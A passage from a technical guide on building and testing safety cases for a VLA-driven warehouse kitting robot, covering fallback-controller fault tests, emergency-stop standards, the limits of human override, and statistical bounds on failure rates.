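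The next tests replace the VLA's output with dangerous commands. The fallback controller has to work whatever the VLA does, so the engineers should choose the worst commands that the interface accepts, such as full acceleration towards a dummy hand, rapid changes of direction, impossible values, and a stream of commands that continues after the alarm. Full acceleration can expose the assumption, made in the calculations above, that the arm's speed is constant until braking starts. If nothing outside the VLA limits the speed, an arm that accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared during the monitor's 0.1-second delay reaches 0.75 metres per second, and then needs 0.3 seconds to stop.

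Tests at the switching boundary check whether the calculated limit of recovery is correct. The engineers trigger the alarm with gaps of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.23 metres while the dummy hand approaches at 1 metre per second. According to the braking model, the arm should stop before contact at 0.27 metres and just at contact at 0.25 metres. At 0.23 metres, it should still be moving at about 0.05 metres per second at contact. If it is moving faster than that, the model is too optimistic. The engineers should also hold the dummy hand close to the limit for several minutes, because Jäger and colleagues warn that safety filters can cause chattering, a rapid alternation between commands, which may shake a part loose or wear out the brakes.

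In the last group of tests, engineers disable parts of the robot. When they unplug the depth sensor, the arm should stop, because a missing reading must not count as an empty workspace. When one joint's brake fails, the other joints should still stop the arm within the claimed distance. Otherwise, the claim has to exclude this fault and give a failure rate that justifies the exclusion. The fallback controller's own processor can also fail, and nobody would notice until the controller was next needed. Törngren and colleagues suggest a "live signal" that the supervisor sends continuously, so that the main system can bring the vehicle to a safe condition if the signal stops. On the kitting robot, the main system is the VLA whose mistakes the fallback controller is meant to correct, so a separate hardware timer should check for the signal and cut the motor power if it stops.

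## How to state and test the human override claim

The monitor and the fallback controller deal only with dangers that the monitor recognises. If the kitting robot rolls towards the wrong aisle and no alarm sounds, a person has to stop it. The original override subclaim was that anyone at the benches who sees the robot misbehaving can stop it. This assumes that somebody is looking and sets no time limit.

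A testable version, with illustrative numbers, could read: "This claim covers the released configuration at the kitting benches during staffed shifts. When the base rolls towards the forklift aisle from at least 3 metres away, at up to 0.2 metres per second, and the monitor raises no alarm, in at least 60% of cases a worker stops the base before it enters the aisle. After the stop, the robot stays still until an authorised person restarts it. The claim includes no risk reduction from people preventing strikes by the moving arm."

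A developer who promises much more than 60% from a busy worker will probably struggle to defend the claim, even though that limit looks weak beside the monitor's 4 misses in 10,000.

### Five kinds of override

The word "override" covers several arrangements that need different evidence:

| Override | Who acts | On what information | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Anyone within reach of a button | What they see, hear or feel | Stops and stays stopped until someone resets it |
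| Enabling device | A technician working close to the arm | A direct view of the arm | Moves only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position |
| Correction | A worker or supervisor | A view of the task | Carries on with a changed command |
| Remote takeover | An operator elsewhere | Camera images and robot data, both delayed | Follows the operator's commands instead of the policy's |
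| Permission to restart | An authorised person | An inspection of the robot and its surroundings | Stays still until it receives a separate start command |

An enabling device stops the robot if the technician lets go of the switch or is startled and squeezes it hard, whereas a robot with only a stop button keeps moving until someone presses it. This makes the enabling device a much stronger protection, but only for someone who can keep a hand on it, which a worker filling trays can't do.

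A correction may pass through the same policy that made the mistake. If a worker tells the kitting robot to move left and the VLA misinterprets the instruction, the arm may move towards her. The developer therefore shouldn't rely on a spoken "stop" unless a separate component recognises the word and cuts off the VLA's commands.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation a design rule by placing human override in a layer outside the learned agent, together with recovery procedures and the checks on what the agent may do. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during a task, it cut the share of unsafe actions that continued from 100% to 22.2%. These headline figures measure automatic checks, so they don't show how often a person would intervene successfully.

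Remote takeover needs a rule for what the robot does during the handover. The robot should normally stand still until the operator has understood the scene, because otherwise neither the policy nor the operator is reliably in control of a moving arm.

### What the emergency-stop standard requires

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out design rules for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. The stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as the release of a trapped person. Start commands must have no effect on the stopped operations until someone resets the device by hand, and the reset must not start the machine.

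The stop may be category 0 (an immediate power cut) or category 1 (powered braking, then a power cut), but not category 2, which leaves the power on. According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary from a seller of standards, the risk assessment determines which one to use. Category 1 suits the kitting robot if its gripper needs power to hold a part. ISO notes that equipment such as magnetic chucks or brakes may have to keep working after the stop, and the same reasoning applies to a gripper.

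Another rule is that the decision to press the button must not require the person to consider the effects. A worker who sees a colleague in trouble should not have to predict what the robot will do before hitting it. The kitting robot can meet this rule in most situations, since its arm stops and holds its load. The rule is a serious problem for a humanoid that falls when it stops, because a bystander would have to judge whether somebody is standing where it would fall. ISO exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, but that exemption hardly fits a robot for which stopping is sometimes vital and sometimes harmful.

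The standard also classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which developers may not use as a substitute for safeguards or other safety functions. ISO (1996) already described the emergency stop as a backup, for example in case of failure. A developer who replaced a light curtain with a stop button would be replacing a device that reacts automatically whenever somebody crosses it with one that does nothing until a person has recognised the danger and reached the button.

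The 1996 edition also warned about confusion between active and inactive stop devices, for instance when workers can unplug a portable control panel. The warning matters for wireless buttons because one with a flat battery may look the same as one that works. In a fleet, it can also be unclear which robots a button stops, which ISO calls its span of control. A worker who presses the button on the nearest of three identical robots may not stop the one that is malfunctioning.

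### Counting the seconds

Suppose the kitting robot's arm is moving towards a worker's hand, and a colleague needs 2 seconds to notice, 1 second to decide and 1 second to press the button. The signal takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the arm takes another 0.2 seconds to stop, so the override takes 4.3 seconds in total. The gap closes at 1 metre per second, as it did in the near-collision at the parts bin. If the gap starts at 0.5 metres, the arm reaches the hand after 0.5 seconds, 3.8 seconds before the override could stop it.

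The colleague in that incident needed only one second because he was already watching, but even he would be too late here. The signal and the brakes use 0.3 of the 0.5 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds for a person to notice, decide and press. People take roughly that long to react to a light they are waiting for, so training or a bigger button won't solve this.

The developer therefore cannot count the override as protection against a strike. The button is still worth fitting, because someone can use it to stop an arm that has already trapped a worker and is pressing on her, but the developer must not use it to justify relaxing the limits on the monitor.

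The forklift aisle is a different matter. From 3 metres away at 0.2 metres per second, the base takes 15 seconds to reach it. In 4.3 seconds it rolls only 0.86 metres. Time is no longer the main obstacle, so the developer has to consider each way in which the chain could break. All the values below are illustrative:

| Link | Typical time | Chance of failure, if the earlier links worked |
|---|---|---|
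| A worker is present with a view of the robot | 0 s | 5% |
| The worker notices the robot moving | 1.5 s | 20% |
| The worker understands that the turn is wrong | 0.5 s | 5% |
| The worker decides to stop it | 1 s | 2% |
| The worker reaches and presses the button | 1 s | 3% |
| The signal arrives | 0.1 s | 0.1% |
| The robot stops safely | 0.2 s | 0.01% |

The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances that each link works:

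0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.69.

The worker stops about 69% of wrong turns. Without a person, all of them would end in the aisle, so the override reduces the number that do by a factor of about three. The claim is set at 60% to leave some room for error in the estimates.

With a perfect signal and perfect brakes, the result would still round to 69%, whereas halving the chance that nobody notices would raise it to 77%. A buzzer that sounds whenever the base moves might halve that chance, and the robot would not have to detect that it had taken a wrong turn. But people may stop noticing a buzzer that sounds all day, so the developer would have to test it over weeks.

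The 20% failure rate depends on the deadline. Together, the links after noticing typically take 2.8 seconds, which leaves a worker up to 12.2 seconds to look up. If the robot started 1 metre from the aisle, it would arrive after 5 seconds, leaving her only 2.2 seconds to look up. Each failure percentage therefore applies only to a stated starting distance and speed.

### How quickly people take over, and what they miss

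Most measurements of takeover times come from driving simulators. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. An average would hide the slow responses, which are the most likely to end in an accident, so the developer of the kitting robot needs to know what share of workers act before the deadline.

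Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies of takeover times. Drivers responded more slowly if they were holding a device or looking at another task. They responded faster if a sound or vibration alerted them, or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. A worker at the kitting bench has her eyes on a tray and parts in her hands, and in the case the claim covers, no alarm sounds. The driving figures may therefore underestimate her response time, although pressing a button is simpler than steering a car.

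Rare failures are harder to notice. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images, similar to baggage scans, for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A moving robot attracts more attention than a still picture, so the percentages don't transfer directly, but the kitting robot's serious failures are far rarer than 1 in 100. At its claimed limits, its protection against strikes fails only about once every two and a half years, so many workers will have left the job before they see a failure.

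Supervising several robots divides attention further. Suppose one person supervises ten kitting robots, and each robot raises one false alarm an hour that takes two minutes to check and clear. False alarms from nine of the robots take up about 18 minutes of every hour, so when the tenth takes a wrong turn, there is a 30% chance that the supervisor is already busy. This is higher than any other failure chance in the table. A fleet operator who assigns more robots to each person therefore changes the safety argument, even if the robots themselves stay the same.

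In remote operation, the operator sees a delayed image, and the command then takes time to reach the robot. A delay of 0.3 seconds in each direction lengthens the operator's chain from 4.3 to 4.9 seconds. The base rolls another 12 centimetres in the extra 0.6 seconds, which is acceptable for the aisle hazard.

Steering is more sensitive to delay than stopping. In experiments in the early 1960s, Sheridan and Ferrell found that people operating a manipulator with a delay of a few seconds made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then moved again. This works if the scene stays still while the operator waits. A person walking past a robot arm keeps moving, so remote takeover is better suited to freeing a stuck robot than to avoiding a collision.

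### A supervisor in the seat: the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated, reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | Event |
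|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, but the software keeps changing its classification of her |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises a collision ahead and holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. It had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to be disabled whenever Uber's own system was driving. The operator was supposed to handle whatever the software did not.

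The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The override failed because the operator did not notice the hazard in time. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency. Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video of its operators. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

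A safety case that claimed credit for "a trained operator present at all times" would have been accurate about the car but would not have protected Herzberg. Uber was able to measure where its operators looked. If the kitting robot's developer wants credit for a supervisor, the safety case needs that kind of measurement, collected on ordinary days.

### Complacency as a reason for doubt

A monitor can make the person backing it up less useful. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case that addresses this problem. Operators on the ground review data from a robotic arm used in human spaceflight and look for signs of failure. Fixed rules are difficult to extend to complex anomalies, and tired or busy operators can miss subtle ones. The paper therefore proposes an AI detector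 that works alongside the rules and the operators, with all the results combined on one display.

The argument's guiding principle is that adding the AI should reduce risk compared with the same system without it. One branch of the argument covers limits on what the AI can do, and the other covers the net reduction in risk. The second branch separates cases with an anomaly from cases without one, then divides the anomalies into those the AI detects and those it misses.

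If operators learn to rely on the AI, its misses become more dangerous. Suppose operators working alone overlook 30% of anomalies. If the AI misses 10%, and operators who trust it overlook nine-tenths of those, the total falls to 9%. If the AI misses 40% and the operators behave in the same way, the total rises to 36%, which is worse than having no AI. The condition for a net benefit is

share the AI misses × share of those that operators also miss < share operators miss alone.

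The numbers are invented, but the condition shows what the developer has to measure. A detector's score on recorded data gives only the first factor. Measuring the second requires people who have worked with the detector long enough to trust it.

False alarms cause a different kind of decline. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) includes in the same argument the possibility that frequent false alarms will make operators stop taking the AI's warnings seriously. This is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. The paper uses defeaters to guide evaluation during development, so each one points to a study or design change that the team needs.

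Preliminary tests suggest that false alarms could be a problem. Gasperski and colleagues took events that their models had correctly classified as normal and changed them slightly, for example by shifting the timing by one second. The classification should have stayed the same, but 30 of 150 tests failed, even with the best models. Three other small changes to normal events produced the same number of failures, so a single weakness may explain all four results. In September 2025, the answer to at least one human-factors defeater was still marked as undeveloped. The slides show a training manual as evidence in this part of the argument, but a record of what operators were told cannot establish whether they still check the data after six uneventful months.

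The override claim for the kitting robot needs the same two defeaters. Workers may stop watching the robot because the monitor has always caught the danger, or they may learn to ignore the monitor because most of its stops are false, and both can happen at once. At the monitor's claimed limits, there could be five false alarms for every correct one.

### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or override its output, and halt it in a safe state through a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

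The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products still directly subject to the Act's rules. Machinery is no longer one of those products, so corresponding requirements for the kitting robot should come through the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The Act could still apply directly if the same software evaluated the performance of the workers at the benches, because that is a listed use.

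Article 14 sets no response time or success rate. In his warehouse-robot design, Negri matches the article with a single line about supervisory control and a manual override, which establishes that a control exists. In his baseline design, the operator received only periodic logs, so an override button would have been of little use for a danger that developed between logs. His improved design has live indicators, but a developer who claims that oversight is "effective" should also show that people who see them act in time.

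### The Figure AI lawsuit

A dispute involving the humanoid maker Figure AI is about whether a stop control was properly provided at all. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed a complaint in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

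According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the complaint alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside it, and that Figure had no system for tracking near misses. Gruendel says that he then pushed for an emergency stop to protect employees who worked near the robots, and that the company at first cooperated but later largely abandoned the effort. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, adds that he had recommended maintaining a certified emergency stop and that he lost his job on 2 September 2025.

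Figure denies the claims. It told CNBC that it fired Gruendel for poor performance and that it would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel wants a jury trial and damages. Coverage from November and December 2025 reports no court finding on the facts, and the 2026 survey *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* still describes his claim about the robot's impact force as an allegation.

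If the refrigerator incident happened as alleged, an emergency stop might have prevented a second punch but probably not the first, for the same reason that it cannot prevent a strike by the kitting robot's arm. The complaint also says that Gruendel asked the company to move people away from the robots. Distance would have protected the employee without anyone having to react.

### Drills, lost signals and restarts

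The developer can test the aisle claim by making the kitting robot take wrong turns. Before each drill, engineers close the aisle to forklifts and place an observer out of sight with a separate stop control. Workers know there will be drills over the coming months, but not when. Each drill starts when the robot's base leaves its proper route and ends when the robot stands still or reaches the aisle.

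The participants should be the people who normally work there, including new staff, temporary workers and people on the night shift. Engineers who built the robot are unsuitable because they already know what a wrong turn looks like and where the buttons are. The test should keep the gloves, ear protection, full tray and noisy bench. If managers normally blame workers for production lost to an unnecessary stop, the drills should keep that practice too, because the test needs to measure hesitation.

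Independent video and the robot's logs can show when each step happened: the first wrong movement, the worker's first look, the button press, the signal's arrival and the standstill. The override success rate is the share of all drills in which the robot reaches a safe state before the deadline and the intervention causes no new danger. Drills in which nobody was present count as failures, because an override first requires someone to be there.

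Suppose workers stop the robot in time in 71 of 100 drills. Of the 29 failures, 4 happened because nobody was in view, 17 because nobody noticed in time, 4 because the worker thought the turn was intended, 1 because the worker hesitated and 3 because the worker could not reach the right button in time. This result appears to meet the 60% claim. Since most failures happened because nobody noticed in time, the developer should help workers notice sooner before buying faster electronics.

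But suppose that 30 of the 100 drills were the worker's first, and that only 17 of those succeeded. The success rate was 57% in first drills and 77% in later ones. A real wrong turn will usually surprise people as much as a first drill did, so the claim has not passed. The developer can lower the claimed rate or repeat the drills so often that practice becomes part of normal operation. The second option is legitimate only if the drills continue for as long as the robot is in service.

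Signal tests need no human participants. Negri requires every safety command to arrive within 50 milliseconds. He set this target in response to a scenario in which radio interference blocks a stop command. For a wireless button at the kitting bench, engineers can jam the radio channel, remove the battery, move the button to the edge of its range, and press it while nine other robots are transmitting. A robot that loses contact with its stop button should stop by itself, say within 0.3 seconds. The base would roll 6 centimetres in that time.

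The restart tests begin with a stopped robot and a person beside it. When someone releases the emergency stop button, the robot should not move, even if the VLA has kept sending commands during the stop. The emergency stop instructions must require the authorised person to then inspect the robot before resetting it. Engineers can test this by hiding a dummy behind the base and counting how many people restart the robot without walking round it. If several do, the engineers could move the restart control to a place where people can see the whole robot.

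For remote takeover, the engineers add delay in steps and cut the connection halfway through a movement. The robot should then stop instead of continuing with the last command it received. The engineers should also record every intervention that made matters worse, such as steering the arm away from a shelf and into the space where a worker was standing.

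## How to state and test the claim about the evidence

In testing, the monitor's alarm was late or missing in 4 of 10,000 demands, and in the drills workers stopped 71 of 100 wrong turns. These results only estimate the rates in service, which could be a good deal worse. The evidence subclaim has to state how much worse they could plausibly be and show that the counts come from the right robot in the right conditions.

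A testable version of the claim, with illustrative numbers, could read: "Every result cited in the safety case comes from the released configuration. The test encounters follow a written description of the work at the kitting benches. People outside the development team labelled the outcomes, and nobody used the encounters to train or tune the robot. At 95% confidence, the VLA commands a dangerous motion in at most 1% of encounters, and protection fails on at most 5 in 10,000 demands."

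### Four questions for a reviewer

| Property of the evidence | Question | An answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Did the tests cover the conditions of real work, in realistic proportions? | All the trials took place on cloudy mornings |
| Amount | Which failure rates do the results rule out? | "We saw no failures", with no number of trials |
| Origin | Who ran the tests, and who decided what counted as a failure? | The engineers who trained the VLA labelled the videos |
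| Version | Which software, thresholds and hardware produced each result? | The brake report names the arm but not the software release |

Judging whether the tests are relevant requires a description of real work to compare them with. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, use an operational profile, which gives the probability of meeting each input in service. A component's failure rate is then an average weighted by those probabilities. In the kitting robot's profile, for example, 1% of encounters might happen in low sun and a third of workers might wear gloves. Without a profile, a failure rate has no clear meaning, because the developer could lower it by adding easy trials.

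### How many trials without a failure

Suppose protection fails on a share *p* of demands, and the outcome of one demand does not affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer needs enough trials that a robot at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

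For 5 failures in 10,000 demands, p is 0.0005 and n is 5,990. Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one such test in twenty would come out clean. It does not mean that this robot has a 95% chance of meeting its limit, which would also depend on how plausible that was before the test.

| Claim | Limit | Failure-free trials needed |
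|---|---|---|
| VLA's dangerous commands | 1 in 100 encounters | 299 |
| Protection as a whole | 5 in 10,000 demands | 5,990 |
| Monitor alone | 4 in 10,000 demands | 7,488 |
| Fallback controller alone | 1 in 10,000 demands | 29,956 |

Testing the monitor and fallback controller together takes far fewer trials than testing each against its own share of the allowance. Separate tests still help identify which part failed.

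The developer can't wait for 5,990 real demands, because that would take one robot about 30,000 hours, or seven and a half years. About 200 demands arise in 1,000 hours, and even if protection handled all of them, the result would rule out only failure rates above 1.5%, which is 30 times the limit. The developer therefore has to argue that injected and simulated demands resemble real ones.

A test with no failures also gives much weaker evidence about rare conditions. If 1% of the 5,990 demands happen in low sun, the test contains about 60 of them. Sixty trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 5% in low sun. If the top claim sets a separate limit for low sun, that condition needs its own full set of trials.

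### What to do with observed failures

Suppose the VLA commands a dangerous motion in 3 of 1,000 encounters. The observed rate is 0.3%, but a worse VLA could have produced the same count by luck. To find the upper bound, the developer looks for the true rate at which 3 or fewer dangerous commands would have only a 5% chance. With *k* failures in *n* trials, this means solving

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

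for p, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The answer here is about 0.8%, so the result supports the 1% claim. Four dangerous commands would also have supported it, but five would have raised the bound to slightly over 1%.

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies whose inner workings are unknown, uses a Clopper–Pearson interval because the usual normal approximation is unsafe for failure rates near zero. With 3 failures in 1,000, the approximation gives an upper bound of only about 0.6%. With no failures, the bound is zero even if the developer ran only five trials. According to *AnyRank* (2026), the robotics literature typically relies on such approximations, although hardware tests are often too small for them.

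By the same calculation, the monitor's test results do not yet support its claim. Its 4 misses in 10,000 demands equal the limit, but the 95% upper bound is 9.2 in 10,000. To support the claim, the developer would need about 22,900 demands with no more than four misses. A monitor has to be much better than its limit to pass a test of reasonable size. Even a monitor with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would have less than an even chance of completing 7,488 demands without a miss.

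For the human override, the developer needs a lower bound on the success rate. The 71 successes in 100 drills give a lower bound of about 63%, which supports the 60% claim for drills in general. But the 17 successes in 30 first drills are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%.

### Ten repeats of one scene

All these formulas assume independent trials drawn from the same conditions. If a test places the same hinge in the same tray ten times, the last nine attempts may add little information.

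For example, *Failing Forward* (2026) reports 50 trials in which a robot arm tried to pick up a yellow cube, ten from each of five starting positions. The paper tested one trained policy with and without guidance that adjusts its actions using what it learned from failed attempts. Without the guidance, the success rates at the five positions were 20%, 0%, 70%, 90% and 70%, an average of 50%. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 36% to 64%. But position clearly had a large effect and only five were tested, so the trials were not independent draws from all the places where a cube might lie.

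A common correction is

effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (repeats per scene − 1) × ρ),

where ρ measures how alike the outcomes within one scene are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. The published success rates imply a ρ of roughly 0.47, so the 50 trials contain about as much information as 10 independent ones. The range then widens to about 19% to 81%. This matters less for the paper's own purpose, which was to measure the effect of the guidance from the same five positions, and the guidance improved the result at each of them.

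For the kitting robot, 5,990 demands without a failure could come from 599 scenes, each repeated ten times. If a scene always produces the same outcome, the developer has only 599 independent trials. Those trials rule out only failure rates above 0.5%, which is ten times the limit. Reusing the same objects across tests causes the same problem. A thousand encounters with one pair of gloves provide little evidence about other gloves, and a thousand tests on one robot do not show how much brakes vary between robots.

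The simplest remedy is to draw a new combination of person, clothing, part, light and hand movement for each trial. If new scenes are expensive, the developer can repeat each one, average its results and count the average as one result.

### Stopping when the results look good

The bounds also assume that the developer fixed the number of trials in advance. A VLA that commands a dangerous motion in exactly 1% of encounters would pass a single test of fixed size at most 5% of the time. If the engineers instead recalculate the bound after every encounter and stop as soon as it falls to 1%, the VLA's chance of passing within 1,000 encounters rises to about 12%, because each recalculation is another chance to pass by luck. The chance of passing continues to grow if they keep testing.

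Restarting the test after a failure is worse, because a team can eventually pass without improving anything. If protection fails on exactly 5 in 10,000 demands, each attempt at 5,990 trials has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. A team that discards every failed attempt and starts again will more likely than not pass by the fourteenth attempt.

A sequential test lets the team look as often as it likes by making early success harder to claim. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses the same kind of betting as the barrier monitor of Cao and colleagues. To test a limit p₀, the evidence starts at 1, and after each trial the tester updates it:

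new evidence = old evidence × (1 + stake × (p₀ − outcome)).

The outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Before each trial, the tester chooses a stake between 0 and 1 ÷ (1 − p₀). If the true failure rate is p₀ or higher, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whatever rule the tester uses to decide when to stop.

With the largest stake, the evidence reaches 20 after exactly 5,990 clean trials, as in the fixed-size formula, but one failure reduces it to zero permanently. With half that stake, the robot needs about 12,000 clean trials, and each failure adds about 2,800. A robot that fails once therefore passes after roughly 14,800 trials. A fixed-size test that allowed for one failure from the start would have needed about 9,500, but the extra trials leave the developer free to continue testing.

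A poorly chosen method can require an impractical amount of testing. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that also remains valid at every stopping time and applies to any yes-or-no failure. But the bound does not account for the small variance of rare events, so the kitting robot would need about 14 million failure-free demands to show a failure rate of at most 5 in 10,000.

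### Sequential comparisons of robot policies

Most of the recent sequential tests in robotics compare two policies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) present one, called STEP, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false conclusion. STEP divides this chance among the trials and calculates beforehand which results would justify stopping after each one. In their experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than other leading sequential methods. When they applied an ordinary fixed-size test after every trial, that test exceeded its stated error rate.

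| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy or condition | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two VLAs | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Stacking cubes in simulation, two policies | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

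In the carrot result, the gap of eight percentage points, with 100 trials per policy, was too small for any of the practical tests to reach a decision. The result is useful because many researchers would have concluded that one policy was better.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to partial credit with a test called N-SCORE. A yes-or-no measure counts a robot that completes 90% of a task as a failure, the same as one that never moves. N-SCORE multiplies its evidence by 1 + stake × (new policy's score − old policy's score) after each pair of trials. On data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests of yes-or-no success.

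Neither method puts a limit on a single policy's failure rate, so neither can replace the 5,990 demands. They could help the kitting robot's developer find out whether reflective sleeves or low sun make the VLA worse, since STEP can compare one policy in two conditions. However, detecting a difference between small rates takes many encounters, roughly 1,800 in each condition to tell 1% from 2% with an ordinary fixed-size test. Partial credit can help if the score measures something relevant to safety, such as the smallest gap between arm and hand, but a better average gap does not show how often the arm strikes someone.

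### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A simulator can produce thousands of encounters overnight, but its failure rate may differ from the real one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the difference with a small set of paired trials, in which the robot meets the same situation in reality and in simulation. Their method, SureSim, estimates

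real performance = average score in all simulations + average of (real score − simulated score) in the pairs.

Suppose the kitting robot's VLA commands a dangerous motion in 0.4% of all simulated encounters. In 500 paired encounters, it does so five times in reality and three times in simulation. The simulated rate in the pairs was therefore 0.4 percentage points too low, and adding this difference to the overall simulated rate gives a corrected estimate of 0.8%. SureSim then computes a confidence interval for the corrected estimate. The interval is valid even for small samples, provided the developer drew the paired encounters at random from the same distribution as the rest.

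Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added simulated trials with hundreds of other objects. For one policy, they tried each real object from five positions and averaged the scores so each object counted once. They also averaged 20 slightly varied simulations for each real starting position to reduce random differences.

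| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy π0, three positions | −0.05 | None |

Without the fourth position, which was difficult in both reality and simulation, the simulator could no longer predict which real trials would go better. Running more simulated trials does not solve this, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000.

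*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, control variates, which subtracts the part of the real variation that the simulator predicts. *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to make such predictions even for situations without paired trials. Badithela and colleagues caution that the control-variate interval they tested has no guarantee for small samples. When they checked it using one simulator in place of reality, the intervals sometimes contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

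These methods save much less testing when failures are rare. Suppose protection never fails in simulation or in 500 paired demands. The correction is zero, but real failures that the simulator misses could still occur on up to 0.6% of demands, twelve times the kitting robot's limit. Showing that they occur on no more than 5 in 10,000 demands takes 5,990 pairs without such a failure, the same number of demands as without a simulator. The simulator is still useful for finding dangerous scenes that engineers can reproduce on the real robot.

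Learned simulators, which predict future camera images from the robot's actions, can also make a bad policy look safe, for example by predicting a firm grip when the real part would slip. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that such models are insensitive to failure. The paper's repair raised the share of failures recognised three quarters of the way through an episode from 53% to 70%, with false alarms held at 10%. But these episodes were part of the training data, so the result does not show how well the repaired model handles new ones.

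### Formal, statistical and empirical evidence

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, sort safety evidence by how strong a statement it can support. The kitting robot needs all three of their categories:

| Evidence | What it supports | Kitting robot example | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | A property holds in an explicit model | After an alarm, no VLA command reaches the motors before a reset | The real robot differs from the model |
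| Statistical | A failure rate stays below a bound, under stated assumptions | Protection fails on at most 5 in 10,000 demands | Conditions or versions outside the sample |
| Empirical | The robot behaved in a certain way in particular trials | The arm stopped for a dummy hand in 20 demonstrations | Rare or untested cases |

A formal proof is the strongest of the three within its model, but nobody can produce one for the whole VLA. Bensalem and colleagues propose statistical guarantees because methods for verifying neural networks can handle only a limited number of neurons or varying inputs, and modern networks have millions or billions of neurons.

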